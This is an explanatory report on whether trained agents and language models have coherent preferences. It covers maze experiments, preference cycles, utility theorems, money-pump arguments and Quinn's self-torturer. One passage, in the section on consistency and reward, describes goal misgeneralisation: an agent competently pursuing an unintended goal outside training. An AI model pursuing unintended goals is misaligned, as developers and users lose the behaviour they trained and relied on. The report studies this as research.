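# Do trained AI agents have coherent preferences, and what is their objective?

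## What are preferences in a trained agent, and when are they coherent?

Reinforcement learning builds a program by trial and error. The program acts, a training process gives its behaviour a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the resulting program an agent. Agents often face situations that did not occur in training, and they still choose one action over another. Whether such choices form a set of preferences, and what the agent's objective then is, are questions for decision theory as much as for computer science.

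In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained an agent to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in a maze of eight by eight squares. Training lasted three million steps, with a new maze in every episode. Reaching the object earned +1 and ended the episode, and every other step earned −0.1. They then placed the agent in mazes with two objects, such as a blue ring and a black diamond, and recorded how often it reached each one first over 100 episodes. They used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs. For an agent trained only on red crosses, 253 of those pairs did not include the object it was trained to reach.

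### Policy, reward and return

The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. In the maze the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with 4.8 million adjustable numbers: a picture of the maze goes in, and probabilities for moving up, down, left and right come out. *Reward* is the number that the training process assigns to a step or, for a language model, to an answer. *Return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. An agent that reaches the cross on its fifth step has a return of 4 × (−0.1) + 1 = 0.6, while one that wanders for all 200 permitted steps ends on −20. (The training algorithm counts later rewards for somewhat less. Here each further step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.95.)

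The +1 reward affects the maze agent only through the changes training makes to its network. The agent observes only the picture, and once training stops, its policy runs without any reward. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that training episodes were drawn from, here random mazes with one red cross. A maze with two objects is outside it.

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further by rewarding its answers according to human judgements or automatic checks of correctness. Its policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it is easy to give the model two options labelled A and B and see which letter has the higher probability.

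### Preference as a disposition to choose

Experiments on trained agents use "preference" in a narrower sense than everyday speech, where a preference is partly a feeling. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 language models chose between tasks, defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. This definition leaves aside whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure.

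Establishing a disposition takes more than one observation. The maze agent and the objects start on different random squares, so in any single episode the agent may reach the ring first just because the ring was closer. If it reaches the ring first in 93 out of 100 episodes, a preference for the ring is a much better explanation than distance.

Preferences are *transitive* if, whenever the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The clearest violation is a *cycle*, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that must pick a military target. Striking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A,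 it may defend each judgment well, but no set of wrongness scores can fit all three judgments, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Preferences can form a cycle even when each one has a sensible reason behind it. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, and two to three, because he cannot taste the difference in either case and would rather have less sugar. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three. Gustafsson still thinks these preferences are irrational, because a trader could exploit them with a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the drinker but leave him with less than he could have kept for free.

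Preferences are *complete* if, for every two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. If neither is true of some pair, the agent has a *preferential gap* between those options. Gaps are easy to confuse with indifference, so the usual test is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent should now take the improved option, since a small advantage is enough to break a tie, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

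Forced choices hide this difference, because the agent has to pick something. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. They interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. That is plausible, but strict indifference should hold at about one price. If the model answered "A" across a wide range of prices, a gap would describe its preferences better, but three prices are too few to tell.

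Researchers have therefore used proxies to measure completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use the average confidence with which a model picks one option, so a more decisive model counts as more complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. A model that picks among the options at random can get a perfect score on this second measure, so a "completeness" score means little unless one knows which measure produced it.

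### From a ranking to a utility function

A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with these two properties *coherent*, and the word has that meaning here unless a stricter test is given.

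At this stage, the numbers show only the order in which the agent ranks the options. If an agent prefers the cross to the diamond and the diamond to the ring, then 3, 2, 1 represents its preferences, and so does 1000, 2, 1. We have to offer the agent gambles to give the distances between the numbers a meaning.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out how in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities, and it rests on four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, as above but applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some lottery between A and C exactly as good as getting B for certain. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.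 For example, an agent that prefers the cross to the ring must also prefer an even chance of the cross or nothing to an even chance of the ring or nothing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average of u). They construct u by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For example, if the agent is indifferent between the diamond for certain and a 60 per cent chance of the cross with a 40 per cent chance of the ring, the diamond's utility is 0.6. The function is unique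 apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

The theorem implies only that the agent's choices look as if it maximised the expected value of u, not that it computes u or stores it anywhere. The maze choices are between objects, never between gambles, so they can test transitivity and completeness but not continuity or independence. Even a perfect ranking of the 24 objects would therefore fall well short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility.

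### When the chooser is noisy

Real agents rarely choose the same way every time. The maze agent's record for a pair is a frequency, such as 70 episodes out of 100, and a language model's answer is a probability spread over two letters. Coherence then needs a definition that allows for chance, and the most common one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each option one score, s, and sets the probability of a choice by the difference in scores:

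P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If options A and B have equal scores, the agent is equally likely to choose either. As A's score rises further above B's, the probability that it chooses A approaches 1. The Elo system in chess uses the same model, with a 400-point lead giving odds of ten to one. Brown and Young call this model Boltzmann-rationality and use it as their test of coherence.

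The model has a testable consequence. The *logit* of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and under Bradley-Terry the logit of P(A over B) is simply s(A) − s(B). Since the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, it follows that:

logit P(A over C) = logit P(A over B) + logit P(B over C)

Suppose an agent chooses A over B with probability 0.7, and B over C with probability 0.7. The odds for each choice are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. Adding logits is the same as multiplying odds, so the model predicts that the odds of A over C are 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.44, which is a probability of about 0.845. An agent that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would still have a clear ranking, but no set of scores would reproduce its choices. With 24 objects, the model has to fit 276 pairs using 24 scores, so many patterns of choices would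 not fit it.

Bradley-Terry scores also differ from von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, although distances are meaningful in both. The gap between two scores measures how reliably the agent picks one option over the other, while the gap between two utilities shows how much risk the agent would take to get the option it prefers. An agent might choose a $10 note over a $5 note every time without caring much about the difference.

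Wasson and colleagues apply several looser tests to the moral choices of language models. One test requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair, and a stricter version requires nine tenths. Another allows a mixture, in which the model draws one of several transitive rankings at random for each choice. The table shows how much these tests differ when the agent chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.7 each.

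| Test | What P(A over C) must be |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | about 0.845 |
| One ranking, followed at least half the time | 0.5 or more |
| A mixture of rankings | 0.4 or more |
| One ranking, followed at least nine times in ten | no value passes, since 0.7 is already too low |

An agent can pass the mixture test even though its majority choices form a cycle. This happens if, each time it has to choose, the agent follows one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, drawn at random with equal probability. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although every single choice follows a transitive ranking. Whether to call this agent coherent depends on whether we require it to have a single objective.

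### Counting cycles

A simpler measure, *cycle probability*, does not use the scores. It is the share of triples of options on which the agent's pairwise choices form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Wang and colleagues compute it over every triple for which they have all three choices, while Mazeika and colleagues sample triples at random.

If an agent picks one option from every pair, checking triples is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose it picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it picks C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it picks A over C, then A, C and D form one. By the same reasoning, any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

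An agent that flips a coin for every pair has a cycle probability of 1/4, which is the baseline for judging a result. Three options form three pairs, and two possible answers for each pair give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. Six of these match the six ways of ranking three options. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, and 2/8 is 1/4. A cycle probability of 5 per cent is therefore a fifth of the random rate, while 20 per cent is close to random, even though four in five triples contain no cycle.

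For large sets of options, 1/4 is also close to the maximum share of triples that can be cyclic. In every triple without a cycle, one option beats both of the others, and some such triples are unavoidable however the wins are spread. With 24 options, at most 572 of the 2,024 triples (28 per cent) can be cyclic, and with several hundred options the maximum is barely above 25 per cent. So a score near 1/4 could come from an agent with no preferences or from one with thoroughly circular preferences. Repeating the questions can tell them apart, because the cycles of an agent that chooses at random appear in different triples each time.

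Noise also produces cycles in agents that have a consistent ranking. The agent above, with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, fits Bradley-Terry exactly. If it is asked about each pair once, the chance of a cycle is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 in one direction plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 in the other, or about 15 per cent. For a more decisive agent that fits Bradley-Terry equally well, but whose first two probabilities are 0.9, the chance is about 2 per cent. So when cycle probability falls from one model to the next, some or all of the fall may come from more decisive choices, and interpreting it requires a separate measure of decisiveness.

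The score also depends on the order in which the experimenter lists the options. A language model that always picks the first option will score about 1/4 if the experimenter shuffles the order for each pair. If the experimenter always lists the options alphabetically, the same model will score zero because its choices will rank them in alphabetical order.

### Consistency, reward and internal goals

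Discussions of what AI agents want often conflate three questions: whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another, whether they serve the reward it was trained on, and whether anything inside the agent represents a goal. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

Consistency depends only on how an agent's choices relate to each other, so one can check it without knowing how the agent was trained. An agent trained to reach red crosses could rank all 24 objects without cycles and put the red cross last. It would have earned full reward in training, where the cross was the only object to go to, but would forgo the reward whenever another object was available. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. An agent could also go straight to the red cross whenever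 one is present, yet have cyclic preferences across the 253 pairs without one. Neither object in those pairs earns the +1 training reward, so the cycles don't contradict any ranking set by the reward.

Wasson and colleagues treat a transitive order as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model really weighs values, since a process with no moral content could produce the same order. For example, a maze agent that simply steered towards the largest patch of red would rank objects very consistently, but there would be little reason to say it had a goal concerning crosses or rings.

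Mazeika and colleagues recorded the internal activity of language models as they read a description of a single outcome. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of that activity, to predict the utility that the model's choices implied for the outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices did. This is good evidence that the network contains information about how the model ranks outcomes before it compares them. It is weaker evidence that the network uses this information when it chooses, because a probe can detect activity that has no effect on the choices as easily as activity that causes them. Testing this would require altering the activity and checking whether the choices change.

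## Does a money pump show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, but that alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with having them. The best-known argument against them has two premises, and philosophers dispute both. The first is that an agent with cyclic preferences is open to a money pump, and the second is that an agent open to a money pump is irrational.

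### Mr. S and the department head

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, published the first money pump and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In their example, Mr. S can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor because the prestige outweighs the extra $500, and associate to assistant professor for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

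The department head knows this and offers him a better job for a small consideration, then another.

| Mr. S gives up | He receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professorship and $25 | Associate professorship | $25 |
| Associate professorship and $25 | Full professorship | $50 |
| Full professorship and $25 | Assistant professorship | $75 |

The original story ends as the head makes the third offer. If Mr. S accepts it at the same price, he is back where he began and $75 poorer, and the head can repeat the offers.

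Davidson and colleagues gave a different argument before they told this part of the story. A preference ranking is supposed to guide choice, and a choice is rational if the chooser prefers none of the other available options to it. Mr. S can't make such a choice, because whichever of the three jobs he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant the payments themselves to prove anything, although most later writers have read the story that way.

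The pump depends on several assumptions. One is that Mr. S would pay some amount for each trade, even if it is less than $25. Another is that the assistant professorship he buys back is the same option as the one he gave up. Otherwise, he has not returned to where he started.

Mr. S's preferences must also stay fixed while he trades. Davidson and colleagues noticed that if each choice expressed only a momentary ranking, three choices could never reveal a cycle, because each might come from a different ranking. They therefore favored treating preferences as lasting dispositions. They would reconsider their verdict if Mr. S changed his mind about two of the jobs halfway through.

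Finally, Mr. S has to judge each offer as if it were the only one he would ever get. Decision theorists call this *myopic* choice, and it is the easiest assumption to attack.

### The foresight objection

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who foresees the whole sequence of offers can stop trading. Keeping the sequence secret would not answer this objection, because a person who loses money to a better-informed trader need not be irrational. So to show irrationality, the pump has to work on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

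Such an agent can use *backward induction*, which means working out what it would choose at the last step, using that to work out its choice at the step before, and so on back to the start. Gustafsson's coffee drinker, who prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, starts with a cup with one lump. A trader will offer him three lumps for his one, then two for the three, and then charge him five cents to exchange the two for one. The trader makes each later offer only if the drinker has accepted the one before.

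If he reached the last offer, he would pay five cents to swap two lumps for one, because he prefers one lump even at that price. So at the second offer he can either keep three lumps or end up with one lump and five cents less, and he keeps the three. At the first offer he can have three lumps or one, and he prefers three, so he makes that one free trade and stops. Schick's objection is usually put as a refusal to trade at all, whereas here the drinker trades once, but he loses nothing in either case.

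Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) replied with a more persistent trader, who makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer the drinker refuses. The drinker can't keep his original cup by refusing, because he would give in later. If he refuses the first offer, backward induction predicts that he will accept the other two and end up with two lumps. If he accepts it, he will accept the others too and end up with one lump and five cents less. He prefers the second outcome, so he makes all three trades.

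This reasoning has a gap. To work out what would happen if he refused the first offer, the drinker must assume that he would choose rationally afterwards. But according to the argument, refusing is a mistake, and someone who has just made a mistake might expect to make more. Gustafsson shows that predictions of later irrational choices are enough to stop the pump, even if the drinker could reach all of those choices only by mistake.

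### A pump that starts with the bill

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, closed the gap by reversing the order of the offers. The drinker again holds a cup with one lump and knows everything that will happen. The decision tree is a single line with three exits:

1. The trader offers to let him keep his one lump for five cents. If he pays, the trading is over.
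2. If he refuses, the trader offers him two lumps for his one, free of charge. If he accepts, the trading is over.
3. If he refuses again, the trader offers him three lumps for his one, also free. If he refuses this as well, he keeps his one lump and has paid nothing.

At the third offer he would take the three lumps, which he prefers to one. The second offer is therefore a choice between two lumps now and three lumps later, and he would take two. The first offer is then a choice between paying five cents to end up with one lump and paying nothing to end up with two. He prefers one lump to two by more than five cents, so he pays, though he could have kept the same cup for free by refusing all three offers.

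Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so the drinker never has to trust himself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer is rational, so that he still trusts himself at the second offer. Suppose refusing the second offer is also rational. Then he would expect to end up with three lumps, but he prefers the two he could have at once, so refusing the second offer is not rational. A rational drinker would therefore accept two lumps at the second offer. But he prefers the first offer, one lump less five cents, to two lumps, so refusing the first offer is not rational either.

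The drinker can end up paying much more than five cents. Suppose that paying one more cent never reverses any of his preferences, however much he has already paid. The trader can then set up a series of about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, and by the same reasoning the drinker accepts the first, at $1,000,000.02. Gustafsson does not think the amount matters, since the argument only requires that the drinker pay something for what he could have kept for free. The pump also works on longer cycles, with one extra offer for each extra option.

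Some philosophers continued to rely on the foresight objection after this reply. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) names two who did so, in 2020 and 2022.

Arif Ahmed proposes another way for a far-sighted agent to escape the pump, which he calls self-regulation. The agent avoids, where it can, any step that might rationally lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list. The drinker would never pick one lump less five cents from a list that included one lump for free, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that the proof above applies to this drinker as well, and he adds a pump that self-regulation cannot stop. In this pump, the drinker holds a ticket with equal chances of one, two or three lumps. He can pay five cents to keep it and leave. Otherwise the draw takes place, and the trader offers to swap whatever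 he wins for the cup he prefers to it, for ten cents. He would accept any of these swaps, so if he refuses to pay at the start, he ends up with the same chances but pays ten cents instead of five. Both paths lead to something he would not have picked from the full list, so self-regulation rules out neither, and he pays the five cents.

### Dougherty's ice cream

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) answers Schick using *dominance* instead of backward induction. Dominance is the principle that one should take an option that is better whatever else happens. In the paper's example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. Mr Whippee will offer her strawberry for her vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. He makes all three offers whatever she does.

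The table shows what she ends up with, in pints of vanilla (V), strawberry (S) and chocolate (C), for each way she might answer the later offers.

| Second and third offers | If she accepts the first | If she refuses the first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1V, 1S, 1C, less the fee | 2V, 0S, 1C |
| Accepts, then refuses | 0V, 1S, 2C, less the fee | 1V, 0S, 2C |
| Refuses, then accepts | 1V, 2S, 0C, less the fee | 2V, 1S, 0C |
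| Refuses both | 0V, 2S, 1C, less the fee | 1V, 1S, 1C |

In every row, if she accepts, she gets one more pint of strawberry, gives up a pint of vanilla and pays the fee. She prefers that exchange, so she accepts without having to predict anything about herself. The same reasoning applies to the other two offers, so she accepts all three and ends up with the ice cream she started with, but has paid the fee.

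The same pattern appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Brian Hedden uses this similarity to defend agents like Jones, since we don't usually call the prisoners irrational. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners want different things, while Jones has the same preferences at every offer and knows what she has already done. On his view, she should be able to coordinate with herself, but her cyclic preferences prevent it.

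Dougherty's pump applies to fewer cases than the upfront one. Jones must have the same preferences between flavours however much ice cream she holds, and the goods must come in units that she can hold side by side. It would not work on Mr. S, who is choosing one job. Her choices must also be causally independent. If accepting the first trade would make her accept the others, and refusing it would make her refuse them, she should compare accepting every trade (the top left of the table) with refusing every trade (the bottom right), and refuse. Dougherty thinks her choices are independent enough if they don't change her later preferences and she always decides on the basis of her preferences alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because a choice might also damage her later rationality. But the two pumps depend on different assumptions, so a critic has to find fault with both.

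### Keeping to a plan

The drinker could avoid paying if he were *resolute*, meaning that he adopts a plan and keeps to it even when he would otherwise choose differently. His plan would be to refuse every offer. This is difficult at the third offer, when he has one lump and the trader offers him three for nothing. He has to refuse even though he prefers three and no further offers will follow.

Gustafsson examines several accounts of how an agent with cyclic preferences might stick to a plan to refuse later offers. If the agent simply acts against his preference, he turns down what he wants more, all things considered, which Gustafsson regards as irrational in itself. If he changes his preferences when he adopts the plan, he gives up the cycle, as the money-pump argument recommends. If adopting the plan makes him unable to accept later offers, as the ropes held Odysseus to the mast, he has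 used an option that was not in the decision tree. A trader could offer him the same tree without that option, or charge a high price for using it.

Defenders of resolute choice reply that the plan is still worth following, because a drinker who follows it does better than one who never adopted it. That is true at the start, but by the third offer the alternative to following the plan is three free lumps, which he prefers.

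The dispute is about whether we should judge choices one at a time or as parts of a whole course of action. Gustafsson assumes *decision-tree separability*, meaning that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still follow from it. Rabinowicz also thinks the rationality of actions is a local matter. He accepts that a resolute agent escapes the pump but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent might care about whole histories and not only about the state it ends up in. Such an agent could still pursue goals in the world, and the money-pump conclusions would then be much less interesting.

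To be resolute, the drinker also needs a plan worth keeping. To form one, he must choose from all the possible endings at once, even though for each ending there is another he prefers. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if at least one option in it is worth choosing from the whole set, and *vicious* if none is. A resolute agent with a benign cycle can avoid the money pump, but one with a vicious cycle has no rational way to pick its plan.

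### Are the options really the same?

A defender of cyclic preferences can also describe the options in more detail. The drinker prefers paying five cents and having one lump to having two lumps. But he might prefer two lumps to paying five cents for one lump when he could have kept that one lump for free. In that case he refuses to pay.

Davidson and colleagues redescribed options in this way themselves, to protect transitivity. They answered the objection that someone's valuations may change over time by saying that an alternative today and the same alternative tomorrow are two different alternatives. But without some limit, we could redescribe the options in any cycle until no option occurred twice, and no preferences would violate the ban on cycles.

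Sometimes a finer description of the outcomes is clearly right. In John Broome's example, a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. The outcomes are different, because staying at home makes him a coward when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, and it is reasonable to care about that difference.

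Gustafsson therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A rational person may care about cowardice, but Gustafsson thinks he may not care about having missed a chance to keep the cup for free, because once the chance has gone it is a sunk cost. At the first offer the drinker has not yet missed the chance, but he can predict that he won't take it, so Gustafsson treats missing it as a cost that is already certain.

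Gustafsson acknowledges that his rule restricts what people may rationally want, whereas in purely formal decision theory only the structure of their preferences can be irrational. If someone hates being exploited and would give up a better cup of coffee to avoid it, the rule implies that this dislike is irrational. The rule is probably the argument's most disputable premise, and changing the sequence of trades would not make it more secure.

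### When no payment is small enough

The pump also fails if the drinker prefers one lump to two but would give up nothing to get it. Gustafsson thinks that anyone with a strict preference would give up something for it, however little. If even the smallest coin is more than the drinker would pay, the trader can propose a lottery in which the drinker pays the coin only with a small probability.

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, another forum post, points out that this may not be enough. Running a lottery requires a physical process with the right probability, and some probabilities are too small for any process to produce. An agent whose margins were even smaller would be immune. But the post acknowledges that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between all the options. It would always choose A over B when nothing else was at stake, and would go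 round the cycle for free any number of times, but the slightest advantage on the other side would outweigh its preference. This escape from the money pump therefore works only for preferences that hardly matter to the agent.

### Exploitable and irrational

Rabinowicz, who invented the first money pump that works on agents with foresight, accepts that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited. But he denies that this shows its preferences are irrational, and argues that if they are, it has to be shown some other way.

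Most agents will never meet a trader who knows their preferences and has the right offers ready, so if the only fault in cyclic preferences were the risk of losing money, it would be a small one. Gustafsson rejects this reason for caution because he thinks whether someone is rational cannot depend on whom they happen to meet. In his view, preferences that would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The trader is only a device for exposing the conflict, and Dougherty suggests imagining the trader, Mr Whippee, as a kindly old man who wants everyone to have the ice cream they prefer.

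On this view the pump exposes an inconsistency that was already there, as a pair of questions might expose a contradiction in someone's beliefs. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward sets out a related argument that needs no trader, which is that cyclic preferences are irrational because they are inconsistent. He cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who said that finding a cycle in his own preferences made him about as uncomfortable as finding a contradiction in his beliefs.

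Discomfort is weak evidence, however, and the comparison with contradiction is questionable, because each preference in a cycle can have a good reason behind it, whereas two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. Edward takes an example from Johanna Thoma, who compares three flats by size, view and commute and finds that each is better on balance than one of the others. Rabinowicz adds that a preference between two options may apply only when those two are the only ones on offer. Mr. S's preferences would then leave open what to choose from all three, and the argument that he has no rational choice would fail.

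It is also hard to infer from a bad result alone that an agent's preferences are irrational. Imagine an endless series of offers, each of which gives the agent more money than the last, but an agent that accepts them all must give everything back and pay a fee. An agent that simply prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every offer, and so to lose money. Gustafsson answers with backward induction. If rationality required the agent to accept every later offer, then accepting the first would lead to a loss and so would be irrational. Rationality therefore cannot require the agent to accept them all. But wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by accepting one more offer, so Gustafsson does not count an agent as irrational merely for ending up with less than it could have had. On his view, the sign of irrationality has to be exploitation, which means knowingly paying for something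 one could have kept for free.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid the problems with sequential pumps by building one that operates at a single time. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that this version faces parallel objections. He thinks that in both versions an agent may be able to avoid exploitation without curing the irrationality the pump was meant to reveal. If so, an agent that is safe from pumps may still be irrational. Rabinowicz also denies that being exposed to pumps is the same as being irrational.

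### What the argument establishes

Anyone who accepts the premises of the upfront pump has to accept that cyclic preferences are irrational, however long the cycle and however good the reason for each step. The first premise is that a rational agent stays rational, and expects to, at any point it can reach without making a mistake. The agent must also judge each choice only by what can still happen, and if it prefers one option to another, it must still do so when the first is made slightly worse. The offers in the pump must be possible for the options in question. Finally, it must be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free, and preferences that force an agent to do so in one possible situation must be irrational in every situation.

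The conclusion applies only to cyclic preferences. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that preferences can fail to be transitive in other ways, for example if an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Gustafsson gives separate money pumps for such cases and for incomplete preferences, but they need further premises.

The money pump argument is about what rationality requires, not how any person or machine will behave. Gustafsson does not claim that pumps are common or that cyclic preferences usually do harm. Nor is he troubled by the finding that people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely, because those who change their preferences to avoid it are doing what he thinks rationality requires. A maze agent with cyclic preferences over rings and diamonds might never meet a trader, so it could keep those preferences for as long as it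 runs.

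## What does the puzzle of the self-torturer show about coherence?

In a money pump, a trader profits from the agent's cyclic preferences. *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), describes a case in which nobody profits from them. The self-torturer deals with people who keep their word and pay him for every step he takes, but he can still end up far worse off than he started. His preferences also look more reasonable than Mr. S's or the coffee drinker's, so it is harder to say that he should simply give them up.

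### The dial

The self-torturer wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 and starts at 0. Once a week he may advance it by one setting and get $10,000, or leave it where it is. He may never turn it back. Before each decision he can try out any of the settings, so he knows what he is agreeing to.

The steps are so small that he cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far enough apart, and the highest ones are excruciating. If he advances every week, he reaches setting 1,000 after about 19 years with $10 million, and he would gladly give it all back to return to setting 0.

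He therefore prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences form a cycle, although there seems to be a good reason for each. Every step brings more money and feels no worse, and few people would accept lifelong agony for any sum. He also doesn't lack information or willpower, since he knows the terms in advance and could stop whenever he decided to.

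Portmore says in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that cyclic preferences of this kind are common. A smoker, for example, always prefers quitting after one more cigarette to quitting before it, yet she would rather quit now than never. Portmore also shows that Quinn's assumptions support two contradictory pieces of advice. At any setting, the self-torturer can advance once more and then stop, and he prefers that to staying, so he ought to advance. But if he always does what he ought to do, he will go all the way to 1,000. He would rather stay at 0, so he ought not to take even the first step.

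Quinn adds that nobody could identify the first setting that the self-torturer likes less than 0. Low settings are clearly better than 0 and high ones clearly worse, but there is no sharp boundary between them, so his preferences are probably incomplete as well as cyclic. If he had to pick one option from every pair, three of the settings in his long cycle would form a cycle of their own, as happens in any longer cycle. For example, he might pick 400 over 0, 401 over 400, and 0 over 401.

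### A worked example

A smaller dial shows how unnoticed differences in pain can produce a cycle. The numbers are invented for this report. Setting n pays n units of money and causes n²/10 units of pain, measured on the same scale, so its net value is n − n²/10. The agent notices a difference in pain only if it is greater than 3. When it notices no difference, it takes the option with more money. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher net value.

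| Setting | Money | Pain | Net value | Pain added by the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 14 | 19.6 | −5.6 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 15 | 22.5 | −7.5 | 3.1 |

Each step up to 15 looks like a gain to the agent because it doesn't notice the added pain, which is at most 2.9 units. The step to 16 adds 3.1 units, which the agent notices, and it refuses because the benefit is only 1. It therefore stops at 15, where the net value is −7.5, even though the best setting is 5, where the net value is 2.5. If it compares 15 directly with 0, it notices the pain and prefers 0.

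The same dial has much shorter cycles. The agent prefers setting 10 to 9 and 11 to 10, since it notices no extra pain either time. But 11 causes 4 more units of pain than 9 for 2 more units of money, so the agent prefers 9 to 11.

Foresight helps this agent a good deal. If it uses backward induction, it stops at 4, because it predicts that one more step would lead it on to 7, where the extra pain would be noticeable and would outweigh the extra money. The net value of 4 is 2.4, almost the best available. Backward induction is harder to apply in Quinn's case, because the agent would have to know where each preference switches, and Quinn denies that there are definite switching points.

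The example also assumes that pain has a definite amount even where the agent cannot feel the difference. This assumption lets us call 5 the best setting and the steps beyond it mistakes. Much of the dispute about the self-torturer is over whether anything similar is true in that case.

### Choosing where to stop

Quinn's own solution is that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it, even if he would prefer to advance once more when he reaches it. Asgeirsson explains in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that this means giving up a principle of standard decision theory that Quinn calls Strategic Readjustment, which says that an agent should change its plan whenever doing so would serve its preferences better. Quinn thinks earlier choices can bind a rational person.

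Like the resolute coffee drinker, the self-torturer has to turn down something he prefers at the moment of choice. But he can more easily find a plan worth keeping, because many settings are clearly better than both 0 and 1,000. None is perfect, since he would always rather stop one setting later.

That makes it hard to say why he must stop exactly where he planned. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. He has more money, feels no different, and is still at an acceptable setting, so it seems odd to call him irrational. Michael Bratman answers that someone who abandons his plan at 25 has little reason to expect that he will keep to any later plan, so he should expect to continue to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has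 good reason to expect to stop before then, because the last setting is plainly unacceptable.

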